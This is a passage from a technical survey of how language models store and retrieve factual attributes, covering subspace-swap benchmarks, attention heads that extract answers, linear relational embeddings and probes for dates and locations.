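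They also tried to read the entity's identity by using Patchscopes to insert states from each path into another prompt that encourages the model to write a name. The full name appeared for only 12.9% of Llama's original paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. This might suggest that a state can support the right answer before it clearly represents who the person is, though a failed decoding is weak evidence that the identity is absent. Morand and colleagues could recover names from the state at the last token with a decoder trained for the purpose.

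### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A more selective intervention can separate identity from attributes. Suppose a researcher replaces only part of the state at "Paris" with values from the state at "Tokyo", and the model then outputs Asia as Paris's continent but still outputs French as its language. Swapping identities could not produce this combination, because it would also change the language to Japanese.

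The result would also be hard to explain if the state held only an arbitrary code for Paris. Later layers would have to look up the continent and the language from that code, and a mixture of two codes would not match the code for any city. If the state instead has separate parts for separate attributes, changing one part should change only one answer, as it would in the toy transformer with a block for each relation.

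Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around this idea. It covers 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For a city, the intervention at the last token of the name is

$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + W^{\top}W\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}})$$

The rows of $W$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The swap is the same operation as the subspace patching for sport, but the researchers find the directions differently. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $W$ so that the swap produces the desired answer, while the model's weights stay fixed. The multi-task version, MDAS, also trains $W$ to leave the answers to other questions unchanged.

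The benchmark scores these two aims separately. *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the other entity's value. *Iso* (isolation) is the share that leave an untargeted attribute unchanged. The *Disentangle* score is their average. A whole-state swap that always moved the complete identity would score 100% on Cause and close to 0% on Iso, averaging about 50%. An intervention that did nothing would also average about 50%, with close to 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso.

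Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, on facts it usually gets right. On entities held out from training, MDAS had an average Disentangle score of 60.1%, compared with 56.5% for DAS and 40.5% for swapping the whole state. The table gives some of the MDAS results and the accuracy of ordinary linear probes on held-out entities.

| Entity and attribute | Cause (MDAS) | Iso (MDAS) | Linear probe at layer 7 |
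|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| City: country | 66% | 83% | 78% |
| City: language | 52% | 86% | 60% |
| City: latitude | 48% | 91% | 18% |
| Laureate: gender | 78% | 93% | 93% |
| Laureate: field | 58% | 87% | 82% |
| Laureate: country of birth | 28% | 89% | 63% |
| Laureate: birth year | 2% | 85% | 1% |

For continents, the subspace transferred the correct value 69% of the time and rarely changed other attributes. Because the subspace's $W$ was fitted on other cities, this is much better evidence that the name token holds the attribute than a successful swap of the whole state.

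The high Iso score for birth year means very little, since the swap hardly ever changed the birth year either. Even DAS, which was free to disturb other attributes, moved it only 2.3% of the time for held-out laureates. The probe failed too, although it was perfect on laureates from its training set. Birth years may not yet be available at layer 7, where the experiment intervened for laureates. They may also depend on earlier tokens of the name, which it left alone. (For cities the swaps were at layer 16, so the probe and the intervention did not always use the same layer.)

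Swapping the whole state can work from the embedding onward, but swapping only a city's country works only after several layers have processed the name. Subspaces from the early layers did not work on new cities. Cause became fairly high at layer 8, but Iso was only about 50%, so moving the country often changed other attributes too. Iso then rose to about 80% by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. We would expect this pattern if the layers up to that point add the country to the state, or at least make it separable.

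In Llama 2, changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, but language and continent could be separated. Some attributes may be hard to separate partly because the model derives one from another after the query. If it works out the language from the country, changing the country will also change the language, even if the hidden state at the city's name never contained the language separately. The fact that two attributes change together therefore doesn't show that both were available in advance.

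### Was the attribute there before the question?

Many RAVEL prompts reveal the relation before the name. For example, one starts with "city to country: Toronto is in Canada" and then names the city whose country the model must give. However, the state that supplies the new value can come from a text that doesn't prompt for any attribute, such as "Tokyo is a large city". If copying a subspace of that state into a prompt about Paris makes the model place Paris in Asia, the model had information about Tokyo's continent without being asked for it. Huang and colleagues' scores combine such texts with ones that do prompt for an attribute, so they do not isolate this case.

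*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark of interpretability methods, comes closer to isolating it. It tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 on RAVEL's city questions, and separately examined cases where the new value came from a random Wikipedia sentence. In Gemma, swapping the whole state failed to isolate a city's country, with accuracy around or below 50%. DAS improved from the early to the middle layers, and a meaningful signal appeared at the last token of the city's name. Scores were generally lower than with source prompts that asked for an attribute. This could be because a question helps the model prepare the attribute, but *MIB* also notes that Wikipedia sentences reduce accidental successes. A Wikipedia sentence is also a less strict test than a bare name, because it may mention Japan before Tokyo.

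The benchmark's overall scores are less useful for locating the attribute, because the researchers chose the better of two positions at each layer, the end of the city's name or the end of the prompt. A high score may therefore come from the end of the prompt rather than the name. In Gemma, DAS at its best layer reached 85% for continent, 67% for country and 70% for language, compared with 62%, 57% and 56% for the whole-state swap.

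In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to select both the tokens and the subspace for each attribute in Llama 3 8B, so they didn't have to choose the position by hand. When they trained it separately for each entity type, the average Disentangle score was 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for MDAS. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and Iso from 77.9% to 93.9%. Both methods worked best around layer 15, close to the layer 16 found in Llama 2. In a test on three-token city names, one version of the network took the new value from the last token in at least 95% of cases, but often inserted it at the second-to-last token. So the last token is a good place to find a city's attributes, though not always the most effective place to change them.

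### When the intervention does too much

A trained intervention may steer the model to an answer instead of moving information that the model would have used. Sun and colleagues raised this concern about their own method and took several precautions. For example, they hid the queried attribute from the second network, which could otherwise learn to intervene at an effective position only when the question matched the target, and so score well without finding a separate subspace for each attribute.

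DAS and MDAS have a milder version of the same problem. They choose directions for their effect on the output, so the warning by Makelov and colleagues about subspace patches fully applies to them. Testing on held-out entities rules out memorised answers but does not show that the model normally uses those directions. Patching the directions of an ordinary probe, as in the athlete study, is a useful second check.

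An intermediate score can also come from a subspace that seems to hold one variable but actually holds another. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model to compute a true-or-false result, $(o_1 \land o_2) \lor o_3$, which is true if $o_3$ is true or if both $o_1$ and $o_2$ are. Swaps of a subspace that supposedly contained this result worked about 78% of the time. When the researchers grouped the inputs by which swaps worked in both directions, they found that most of the successes came from inputs where $o_1 \land o_2$ was false. The result for those inputs equals $o_3$, so a subspace that tracked only $o_3$ was enough.

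Similarly, a subspace that holds only a city's country could seem to hold its language, as long as people in each test city speak the country's main language. It would fail for Geneva and Zurich, which are in the same country but have different languages. Li and colleagues recommend finding the inputs on which an interpretation works before trying to explain its average score. For a city's language, that would mean checking whether swaps between cities in the same country still succeed.

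## What remains to be done after the query arrives

Finding an attribute at the subject token does not show how much work the model still does once the query arrives. The later layers might only copy "basketball" to the final token, they might have to select it from everything else the name evokes, or they might look up Jordan's sport afresh. These layers provide the best evidence for on-demand extraction. Some attention heads seem to store facts in their own weights, and in one experiment the weights at the final token supplied answers that the state at the name could not have contained.

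### Cutting the path from the name to the final token

To find out when information leaves the name, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to a chosen group of positions by setting those attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later positions. They did this in nine consecutive layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly.

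Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the critical effect in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the entity, whether the name or the query comes first in the prompt. Part of the 60% drop came from blocking the first token of the prompt, which disrupts the prediction whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first token visible, blocking the name lowered the probability by at most about 40%.

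They then multiplied each layer's total attention output at the final token by the unembedding matrix and checked whether the top-scoring word was the model's eventual answer. They call a match an extraction event. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one extraction event.

| What the final token can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the name | 30.2% | 27.8% |
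| Only the name | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the last token of the name and the final token itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

In most prompts, attention brings the answer itself to the final token, not just the entity's identity. MLPs at the final token produced the answer less often, in 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J. But the answer may not have been present at the name already, because each attention head multiplies its input by its own matrices, which could turn the entity's identity into the answer.

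Geva and colleagues argue that the attention heads do more than copy. When they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the entity's name at the point of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. But that is still in the top 2% of a 50,000-token vocabulary, and the heads may only be rotating an attribute that the logit lens misses.

Another of their tests shows that the attention heads depend on processing at the name. When the researchers gave the heads the name's states from an early layer, extraction fell by up to 50%. A defender of the strong claim could reply that the early layers had not yet combined the parts of the name into one identity.

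### Facts in the heads' own weights

To see whether a head stores facts itself, Geva and colleagues computed a score for every pair of words:

$$G(s, a) = e_a^{\top} W_O W_V\, e_s$$

Here $e_s$ is the embedding of a token in the name and $e_a$ the embedding of a possible answer. A head counted as holding the fact if the answer was among the ten highest-scoring words for any token of the name. At least one head passed this test for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The mappings were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, mostly in the upper half of the network, and the heads with the most mappings held hundreds each. One of these heads maps "Korea" to "Seoul" and "Dublin" to "Irish".

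This is probably the most plausible form of the strong claim. A head could work as an associative memory:

$$W_O W_V \approx \sum_k a_k\, s_k^{\top}$$

Each $s_k$ is a vector of length 1 that identifies entity $k$, and $a_k$ is the vector for its answer. If the identity vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying the sum by the vector for Korea leaves almost only the term for Seoul. The state at "Korea" then contains nothing about Seoul, and the head adds that information at the final token. A linear map can still recover the capital from that state, so a probe copied from the head's weights would score well.

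This problem applies to the athlete study because Google DeepMind's team built its main probe from the weights of one head, and that head could in principle have stored the athletes' sports itself. But the team's trained linear probe also worked on new athletes. An associative memory could not do that, because it has no term for an athlete it was not fitted on.

The evidence for stored facts is also rough. The calculation uses raw embeddings, whereas the heads read states that many layers have changed. Some mappings are only hints, such as "van" to "Amsterdam", which happens to be right for Philippus van Limborch. For most extraction events, the test found no head with the fact in its weights.

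### Choosing an answer by adding

If the name evokes many attributes, the model still has to select the one requested. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a transformer that does this by elimination. With 16 relations, each numbered with four bits, the state at the relation's token begins with all 16 of the subject's answers, each in its own block, so the model looks nothing up after the query. Each layer checks one bit and removes the blocks whose number differs from the requested relation's in that bit, leaving 8 answers, then 4, 2 and 1. With $R$ relations, the selection takes $\log_2 R$ layers.

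Pythia 2.8B, the model from the athlete study, seems to do something cruder. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each attention head at the final token directly raises the score of each word, and which earlier token that contribution came from. If a head gives weight $\alpha_j$ to token $j$, whose rescaled state is $x_j$, the contribution of that token to word $a$ is

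$$\alpha_j\, u_a^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $u_a$ is the word's row in the unembedding. They call a head a subject head for a relation if, averaged over prompts, the name contributes more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's words do. In a relation head, the ratio is the other way round. Mixed heads lie between the two.

Subject heads promote attributes of the entity. Relation heads promote many answers of the requested kind, such as sports or countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final token also raise many answers of the right kind without favouring the correct one. The correct answer scores highest because it is promoted both as an attribute of the entity and as an answer of the requested kind, so no single contribution has to identify it alone.

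The invented scores below show how this works for Michael Jordan.

| Word | From the name | From "plays the sport of" | Total | From "is from the country of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 2 | **5** | 0 | 3 |
| USA | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **4** |
| tennis | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The name contributes the same scores to both prompts, including three points for "basketball" when the question is about a country. Chughtai and colleagues observed this effect on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", where a subject head still promoted "basketball" significantly. One head, L22H17, promoted basketball but no other sport. The extra points don't change the answer as long as the country gets more points in total.

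This is hard to reconcile with on-demand extraction, because a model that retrieves attributes only on request should not retrieve Jordan's sport here. It also changes the weak claim. In the usual picture, the query determines which attribute is moved, but a subject head moves its attribute whatever the query is, and the answer is selected only in the final sum. The relation can still have an indirect effect, since it sometimes changes how strongly a subject head attends to the name.

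However, addition alone does not show that the attribute was already at the name. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a model with one attention layer and no MLPs that recalls facts in a similar way. Its relation head and subject head jointly determine the answer, and the subject head filters out attributes that do not belong to the subject. No earlier layer can have enriched the name, so the attention layer has to supply the association itself. Likewise, a subject head in Pythia that promotes "basketball" could be converting Jordan's identity into his sport at the final token. This would happen after the query arrives but would not depend on it. The probe that worked on new athletes makes this unlikely for sport, but the question is still open for other attributes, which have not been tested in the same way.

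Chughtai and colleagues used a small, hand-written sample and counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten predicted words. They found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. In preliminary results from larger models, however, the relation heads depended more on the subject.

### The relation takes control before the entity

Agarwal measured the order of events in four newer models by swapping states at the final token. In one experiment, he kept the entity and changed the relation, putting the final-token state from a prompt about France's language into a prompt about France's capital. If the model then outputs "French", the relation in the inserted state controls the output. In the other experiment, he kept the relation and changed the entity. He inserted the state from a prompt about Japan's capital into a prompt about France's capital and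 counted the swap as successful if the model output "Tokyo".

He tested every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the success rate passed 40% and stayed above 40% at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers in model | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap for thresholds from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 to 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 to 14 |
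| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 to 20 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 to 14 |

The relation came first in every model and at every threshold, though the size of the gap depends considerably on the threshold.

A control rules out the possibility that the inserted state carried a finished answer. Agarwal put the state from a prompt about the language of Japan into the prompt about the capital of France. At the best layer for each model, 79% to 86% of such swaps produced the answer for the original entity ("French"), and at most 11% produced the donor's answer ("Japanese"). So in the middle layers, the final token holds something like "the answer is a language" but does not yet specify an entity. In a test where both the relation and the entity differed, the entity began to dominate within two layers of its onset in all four models.

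The timing does not settle whether only the routing is delayed, as Agarwal holds. After a swap at the final token, the later layers still read "France" from the name, and this may override the inserted trace of Japan even if the final token began to take in the entity much earlier. The entity's onset therefore marks the point where the final token has read enough from the name to stop depending on it. A successful swap also looks the same whether the final token received "Japan" or "Tokyo".

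The order fits the weak claim slightly better. The relation has to arrive first if it steers attention towards the right attribute, but either the relation or the entity could arrive first if an MLP at the final token matches the combination of the two. The extraction events in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J also support the weak claim, because what arrived in those models was usually the answer. But those are different models, and the heads may have helped to produce that answer.

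### What the constant and the subject term supply

An LRE can separate the two contributions because it is the sum of a constant and a term that depends on the subject. Rohweder and colleagues estimated LREs for two relations in OLMo-3-7B, a country's capital and its largest city, and swapped the subject terms. For Australia, for example, they added the constant for "capital" to the subject term for "largest city". They did this for the 22 countries described earlier, whose capital is not their largest city, and repeated the method for the sports and positions of 24 athletes.

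The table shows the number of correct answers for each combination. The neutral term comes from the entity lens, which uses "is known for" in place of a relation.

| Constant for | Number tested | Own subject term | The other relation's | Neutral term | Constant alone | Neutral term of another subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
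| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 | 3 |

Exchanging the subject terms made little difference. With the largest-city term, the capital constant gave the right capital for 12 countries, as many as with its own term, and 11 of the countries were the same. This is more informative than the zero for the constant alone, because a constant gives much the same word for every country and so could hardly give more than one or two of 22 different capitals.

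Addition is again a plausible explanation. The subject term for Australia promotes words connected with Australia, including "Canberra" and "Sydney". The constant for "capital" promotes the names of capitals, so "Canberra" gets support from both terms. If this is right, the query specifies which kind of answer is wanted from among the candidates the subject supplies.

However, the subject term depends on the query. When Rohweder and colleagues tested a term from a prompt about currencies, which has nothing to do with cities, it gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The neutral term was about as weak for countries but nearly matched the original for sport. A generic readout of the name plus a constant is therefore almost enough for an athlete's sport, but for capitals the query seems to contribute more than a constant, perhaps by making the later layers more sensitive to cities.

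These counts have several limitations. The model itself correctly named all 22 capitals, but even the unmodified LRE missed 10 of them, giving Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, for example. The researchers chose the strength of the subject term partly by looking at some of the same countries and athletes. They scored only the first token of each answer, so "Delhi" counted as wrong because the reference answer was "New Delhi". The main result was fairly stable when they re-estimated the constant 500 times from other countries or athletes, but the neutral term's score for position ranged from 7 to 20 out of 24.

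The mother and father relations would have made a stronger test, since they share 748 people and have the same kind of answer. But their LREs agree with the model only 7% of the time, so there were no working LREs to recombine.

### Does the query change what leaves the name?

The state at the name is fixed once the model has read the name, but the query can still determine which heads read that state. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies prompts in which a reference to a time changes the right answer. Changing the relation changed which heads attended from the final token to the name, and the heads that responded to the relation causally supported the prediction, which is the kind of selection the weak claim describes. Such heads can exist alongside subject heads that promote basketball whatever the question is.

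In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to tell which relation a sentence expresses, using what each attention head adds just before the model writes the answer. With five relations to choose from and five training examples of each, the probes were right 90% to 91% of the time in four models. When the researchers kept only what the heads took from the last token of the subject's name, accuracy fell to about 65%, compared with 20% for guessing.

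Most of the usable information about the relation therefore comes from other tokens, such as the word "crosses" in a sentence about a bridge. The type of entity could explain much of the remaining 65%, since the name of a star suggests "constellation" before the question is asked, so that figure may not show that heads take different things from a name depending on the question. The prompts also showed the whole sentence with blanks before the model wrote the name, so the state at the name may already have reflected the relation. These probes identify only the relation, so they can't show where the model found the answer.

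### Lookups that happen after the query

Attention can carry a name's state to the words of the query, where later MLPs can process both together. In "Mozart's mother", "mother" is the first position where the model can combine the person with the relation. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) traces how support for the answer spreads across layers and positions, and describes four stages in recalling a single fact. The model enriches the entity and extracts attributes from it, then goes through enrichment and extraction again for the relation. If this is right, enrichment continues after the name. The later round could contain a lookup keyed to both the person and the relation, which the strong claim requires, or it could just sharpen an attribute that attention has brought from the name.

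Separating these possibilities requires a name whose state cannot contain the answer. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) created this situation by fine-tuning four models, including Gemma 1.1 and GPT-2 XL, on 1,000 invented film casts, mostly real actors in films that do not exist. They then asked for an actor's co-star while running the original model, switching to the fine-tuned weights only at chosen positions.

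Suppose the fine-tuned weights are used only at the final token. The information this token reads from the actor's name then comes from the original model, which was never trained on the invented film. If the model still predicts the right co-star, it must have looked up the name at the final token from the actor's identity. This sometimes worked well. In Gemma, the correct name was among the top five predictions 53% of the time. In other cases, using the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name was enough, which shows that the new fact can also enter the hidden state at the name and pass through the original later layers.

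Using the fine-tuned weights at both positions came close to the fully fine-tuned model. Using them everywhere except those two positions gave almost no correct answers, and using them everywhere except the final token left every model but GPT-2 XL near zero. Some of this dependence may come from learning the format of the task rather than the facts, so the researchers also used a model that had learned the same kind of sentence about other casts. Its attention weights were good enough for recall at the final token. But the MLPs in the last layers had to come from a model trained on the casts in question, so those MLPs seem to contain the new facts.

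This is much better evidence for on-demand extraction than heads with suggestive weights. Its main limitation is that the facts are new. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 short texts may store a fact differently from pretraining, where the fact appears in many contexts over a long time. Nief and colleagues got similar results with Wikipedia articles on films released after Gemma, but those facts were also added late. Nobody can run the same test on a fact like Jordan's sport, because there is no otherwise identical model without that fact.

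### Which results need the strong claim

For newly taught facts, the grafting experiment supports one part of the strong claim, that retrieval happens after the query. It does not show that the attribute is absent at the name, because the fully fine-tuned model also adds information there, and in some cases that was enough. The extra stages that Yu and colleagues describe would require a later lookup only for attributes that no probe can find at the name.

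The weak claim can explain the other results. Heads can extract an answer from an enriched name, information about the relation can reach the final token beforehand and guide that extraction, and a constant can determine whether the answer is Canberra or Sydney. Most of these results could also occur if the heads used their own weights to convert an entity's identity into an answer. "Basketball" is harder to explain as retrieval on demand because it appeared without being requested.

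A model can therefore represent an attribute at the entity's name and still be able to look it up later. Even if a probe finds the attribute at the name, the answer may come partly from the later lookup, so removing the attribute from the name may not stop the model from answering correctly.

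## Which attributes are readable at the name and which are not

Linear maps recover some attributes from a name far more reliably than others. Rohweder and colleagues tested these maps (LREs) in OLMo-3-7B and measured how often each one matched the model's own answer. The rate ranged from 100% for a country's language to 5% for a company's chief executive. It was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

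### Scores for individual attributes

Three studies report scores for individual relations. They use different models, entities and measures, so the numbers in the table are comparable within a column but not across a row.

"Entities per answer" is the object cardinality in the OLMo data. The two LRE columns give faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J gets right, and chose the layer where their edits worked best. Rohweder and colleagues kept every entity and chose the layer with the highest faithfulness on the entities they scored, so OLMo's higher figures are not evidence that it encodes more than GPT-J. "Lens rank" is the typical rank of the model's answer when the entity lens ranks the vocabulary. "Lens top five" is the share of entities for which the true answer is among the lens's top five words. The last column gives how often the direct probes that Ravfogel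 and colleagues trained on T-REx facts known to Llama-3.1-8B rank the correct answer first.

| Attribute | Entities per answer | LRE, GPT-J | LRE, OLMo | Lens rank, OLMo | Lens top five, OLMo | Direct probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language | 1.7 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17 | – | – |
| Birthplace a name suggests | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 21 | – | – |
| Athlete's sport | 63.6 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.36 | – |
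| Person's language | 30.6 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 49 | – | 0.86 |
| City's country | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.71 | – |
| Country's capital | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.42 | – |
| Landmark's country | 9.2 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 49 | 0.30 | – |
| Person's occupation | 26.5 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 550 | 0.12 | – |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 24,000 | 0.00 | – |
| Company's headquarters | 4.1 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 17,000 | 0.02 | – |
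| Country's currency | 1.3 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 31,000 | 0.03 | – |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 5,100 | 0.01 | – |
| Person's mother | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 15,000 | 0.01 | – |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 32,000 | – | – |
| Person's citizenship | – | – | – | – | – | 0.57 |
| Person's place of birth | – | – | – | – | – | 0.35 |

The two birthplace rows test different things. The high-scoring relation covers 31 names and eight possible answers, and Hernandez and colleagues group it with implicit biases. It tests which birthplace the model associates with a name, which may require no knowledge of any particular person. For real people, the direct probe found the first token of the birthplace in only 35% of cases. Similarly, the LRE for the religion suggested by a name agrees with OLMo 97% of the time, but Ravfogel and colleagues list religion and occupation among the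 harder relations for real people in Qwen3-14B. Gender and country of birth were among the easier ones.

No one has tried the direct probes on the relations that LREs handle worst. Ravfogel and colleagues asked Claude for the names of each person's parents and spouse, but did not include these among the seven relations they finally probed for people. Including them might well have lowered the average score for people.

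The differences between relations do not depend much on how the question is worded. In GPT-J, faithfulness ranged from 0.41 to 0.46 across three wordings for occupation, from 0.78 to 0.81 across three for sport, and from 0.84 to 0.87 across four for capitals. The differences depend somewhat more on the model. Across relations, GPT-J's scores correlated at 0.85 with GPT-2 XL's and at 0.71 with LLaMA-13B's, while GPT-2 XL's and LLaMA-13B's correlated at only 0.58.

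Hernandez and colleagues applied the same LREs to states from prompts that contained only the subject, to check whether the solved examples in their prompts had affected the states at the names. Faithfulness was similar, which makes the high scores much better evidence of precomputation. However, they report the check for broad categories of relations, so it does not show whether the score for each relation would be similar without the examples.

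### Salience

Rohweder and colleagues explain the differences by salience. They argue that the more strongly an entity evokes an attribute before the relation is named, the better a linear map can recover it.

They measure salience the same way they did when checking the lens, using what OLMo writes about an entity unprompted. An attribute's prominence is the share of entities for which a distinctive word of the true answer appears in that text.

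| Attribute | Prominence | Lens top five | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Star's constellation | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Person's university | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Country's capital | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| Country's largest city | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Person's father | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Superhero's archenemy | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

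The correlation of 0.57 between prominence and the lens's top five is imprecise because it is based on only 14 relations. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.85. The two measures are also not fully independent. One of the writing prompts, "{} is best known for", is almost the same as the lens's own prompt, so both measures give more weight to whatever an entity is noted for.

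Comparing prominence with LRE faithfulness avoids this problem because LREs use neither prompt. In the published figures for the same 14 relations, prominence and faithfulness have a correlation of about 0.70, so the attributes that OLMo mentions unprompted tend to be the ones that a linear map can recover from the name.

The largest city is an exception. OLMo mentioned it for only 21% of countries, but the LRE agreed with the model 92% of the time. An attribute can evidently be readable at the name even if the model rarely brings it up. (The sample has only 24 countries, and many of their largest cities are also capitals, so the LRE may have had some help.)

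Salience also does not explain why an entity evokes one attribute and not another. The reason may be how often the entity and the attribute appear together in the training data.

### The number of possible answers

An LRE can score higher when there are few possible answers than when there are hundreds. To see how much this matters, Rohweder and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts faithfulness from the lens score and looked at the relations furthest from that line.

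| Relation | Entities per answer | LRE faithfulness | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name's gender | 9.5 | 0.53 | +0.29 |
| Person's university | 1.3 | 0.59 | +0.26 |
| Landmark's continent | 189.4 | 0.92 | +0.24 |
| Company's chief executive | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| Person's mother | 1.0 | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| Person's father | 1.0 | 0.07 | −0.38 |

An LRE's faithfulness can be misleadingly high when a relation has few possible answers, as gender does here. The gender LRE scored 0.53, well above what the lens score predicts, but if the model's answers are evenly split between the two options, a map that gives the same answer for all 19 names would agree with the model about half the time. In GPT-J the score was 0.80, which is better evidence that the map reads something from the name. Even there, edits worked best at the embedding, before any layer had run, so a name's gender may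 already be part of the token's vector and readable without any lookup.

Continents are easier for the same reason. The LRE only has to choose among five, and hundreds of landmarks share each one. Universities are also much easier than their number suggests, because OLMo's first token is "University" for most of them, even though few people in the data share a university.

The map has to pick one name out of the dataset's 968 different fathers, 962 mothers or 287 chief executives. The constant in an LRE can promote names in general, but only the state at the child's name can distinguish one father from another. A score near zero may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task more than the content of the state. The lens gives some support for this. It typically ranks the model's answer for a father around 5,100th, which is poor but better than its rankings for universities or currencies,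 whose LREs are far more faithful.

Object cardinality does not capture this difficulty very well. It is 1.0 for both capitals and fathers, yet the LRE for capitals is faithful. One difference is that the dataset has only 24 capitals. The relation between bands and their lead singers is similar, with 21 singers, a cardinality of 1.0 and a faithfulness of 0.86. Small datasets like these also tend to contain famous entities, so it is hard to separate the effect of having few answers from the effect of fame. A fairer comparison would have each readout choose between the true answer and a fixed number of wrong answers of the same kind. With nine wrong answers, for example, guessing would be right 10% of the time for every relation.

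### Do specific attributes take more layers?

Attributes that are harder to look up might require more layers at the name. Hochman and colleagues compared the lengths of their minimal paths across relations with at least 50 prompts. In some cases, a broad attribute such as a continent needed fewer layers than a specific one such as the location of a headquarters. Different relations also relied on different sets of layers.

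However, the order of the relations differed between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and within each model between the original and alternative paths. Hochman and colleagues describe the link between specific attributes and longer paths as anecdotal. Most of their prompts also name the relation before the entity, so the path lengths are weak evidence of which attributes a model looks up without being asked.

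### Dates and coordinates

Numerical attributes can look unreadable simply because of how researchers score the probes. Accuracy counts a near miss as an error, so a probe that is always two years out scores zero even though it has found the right period. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues' linear probes did badly on birth years and latitudes.

The first token of a year in OLMo holds only three digits, so even the corrected LRE scores for presidents' birth and election years measure agreement only on the decade. Each relation has only 19 presidents, who are also unusual because a surname is often enough to identify them. For election years in GPT-J, edits worked best at the embedding of the last token of the name.

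Regression suits numbers better because it measures how far each prediction is from the truth. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) applied it to Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran each entity's name through the model, in some cases after a short prompt, and recorded the state at its last token in every layer. They then fitted a ridge regression:

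$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Each row of $A$ is the state for one entity, and the matching row of $Y$ is that entity's date or its latitude and longitude. The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The researchers set $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation on the training set. They concluded that the models represent both space and time.

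A later study, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), reused two of their datasets with Llama 2 7B. After filtering, it used 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. An ordinary linear probe for the year fits one direction along which the model's states move as the year increases. The newer method can also fit a curve. It describes dates with smooth piecewise functions (cubic splines with 280 knots) and places with a two-dimensional version. The study reports finding such structures, which it calls manifolds, for both time and space. A model may therefore hold more information about a date than one direction can show.

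Either kind of probe may be predicting the date from related information rather than reading a separately stored date. The later study used inputs such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", which name the artist as well as the song. A probe that detected only Queen's active years would still predict roughly the right date. Similarly, a probe that detected only a town's state would get its coordinates roughly right. A stricter test is to hold out all the works of an artist, or all the places in a state, and check whether the probe can order the works or locate the places correctly.

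### Little-known entities

Datasets of facts include many facts that a model has not learned, and the share varies greatly between relations. GPT-J named the right sport for about 244 of 318 athletes in the LRE dataset, but the right occupation for only about 132 of 821 people and the right mother for about 183 of 994. The larger LLaMA-13B named about 614 of the mothers correctly. These counts exclude the eight or fewer people used as solved examples in each run. A low score for mothers on an unfiltered sample could therefore be mainly due to facts the model has not learned.

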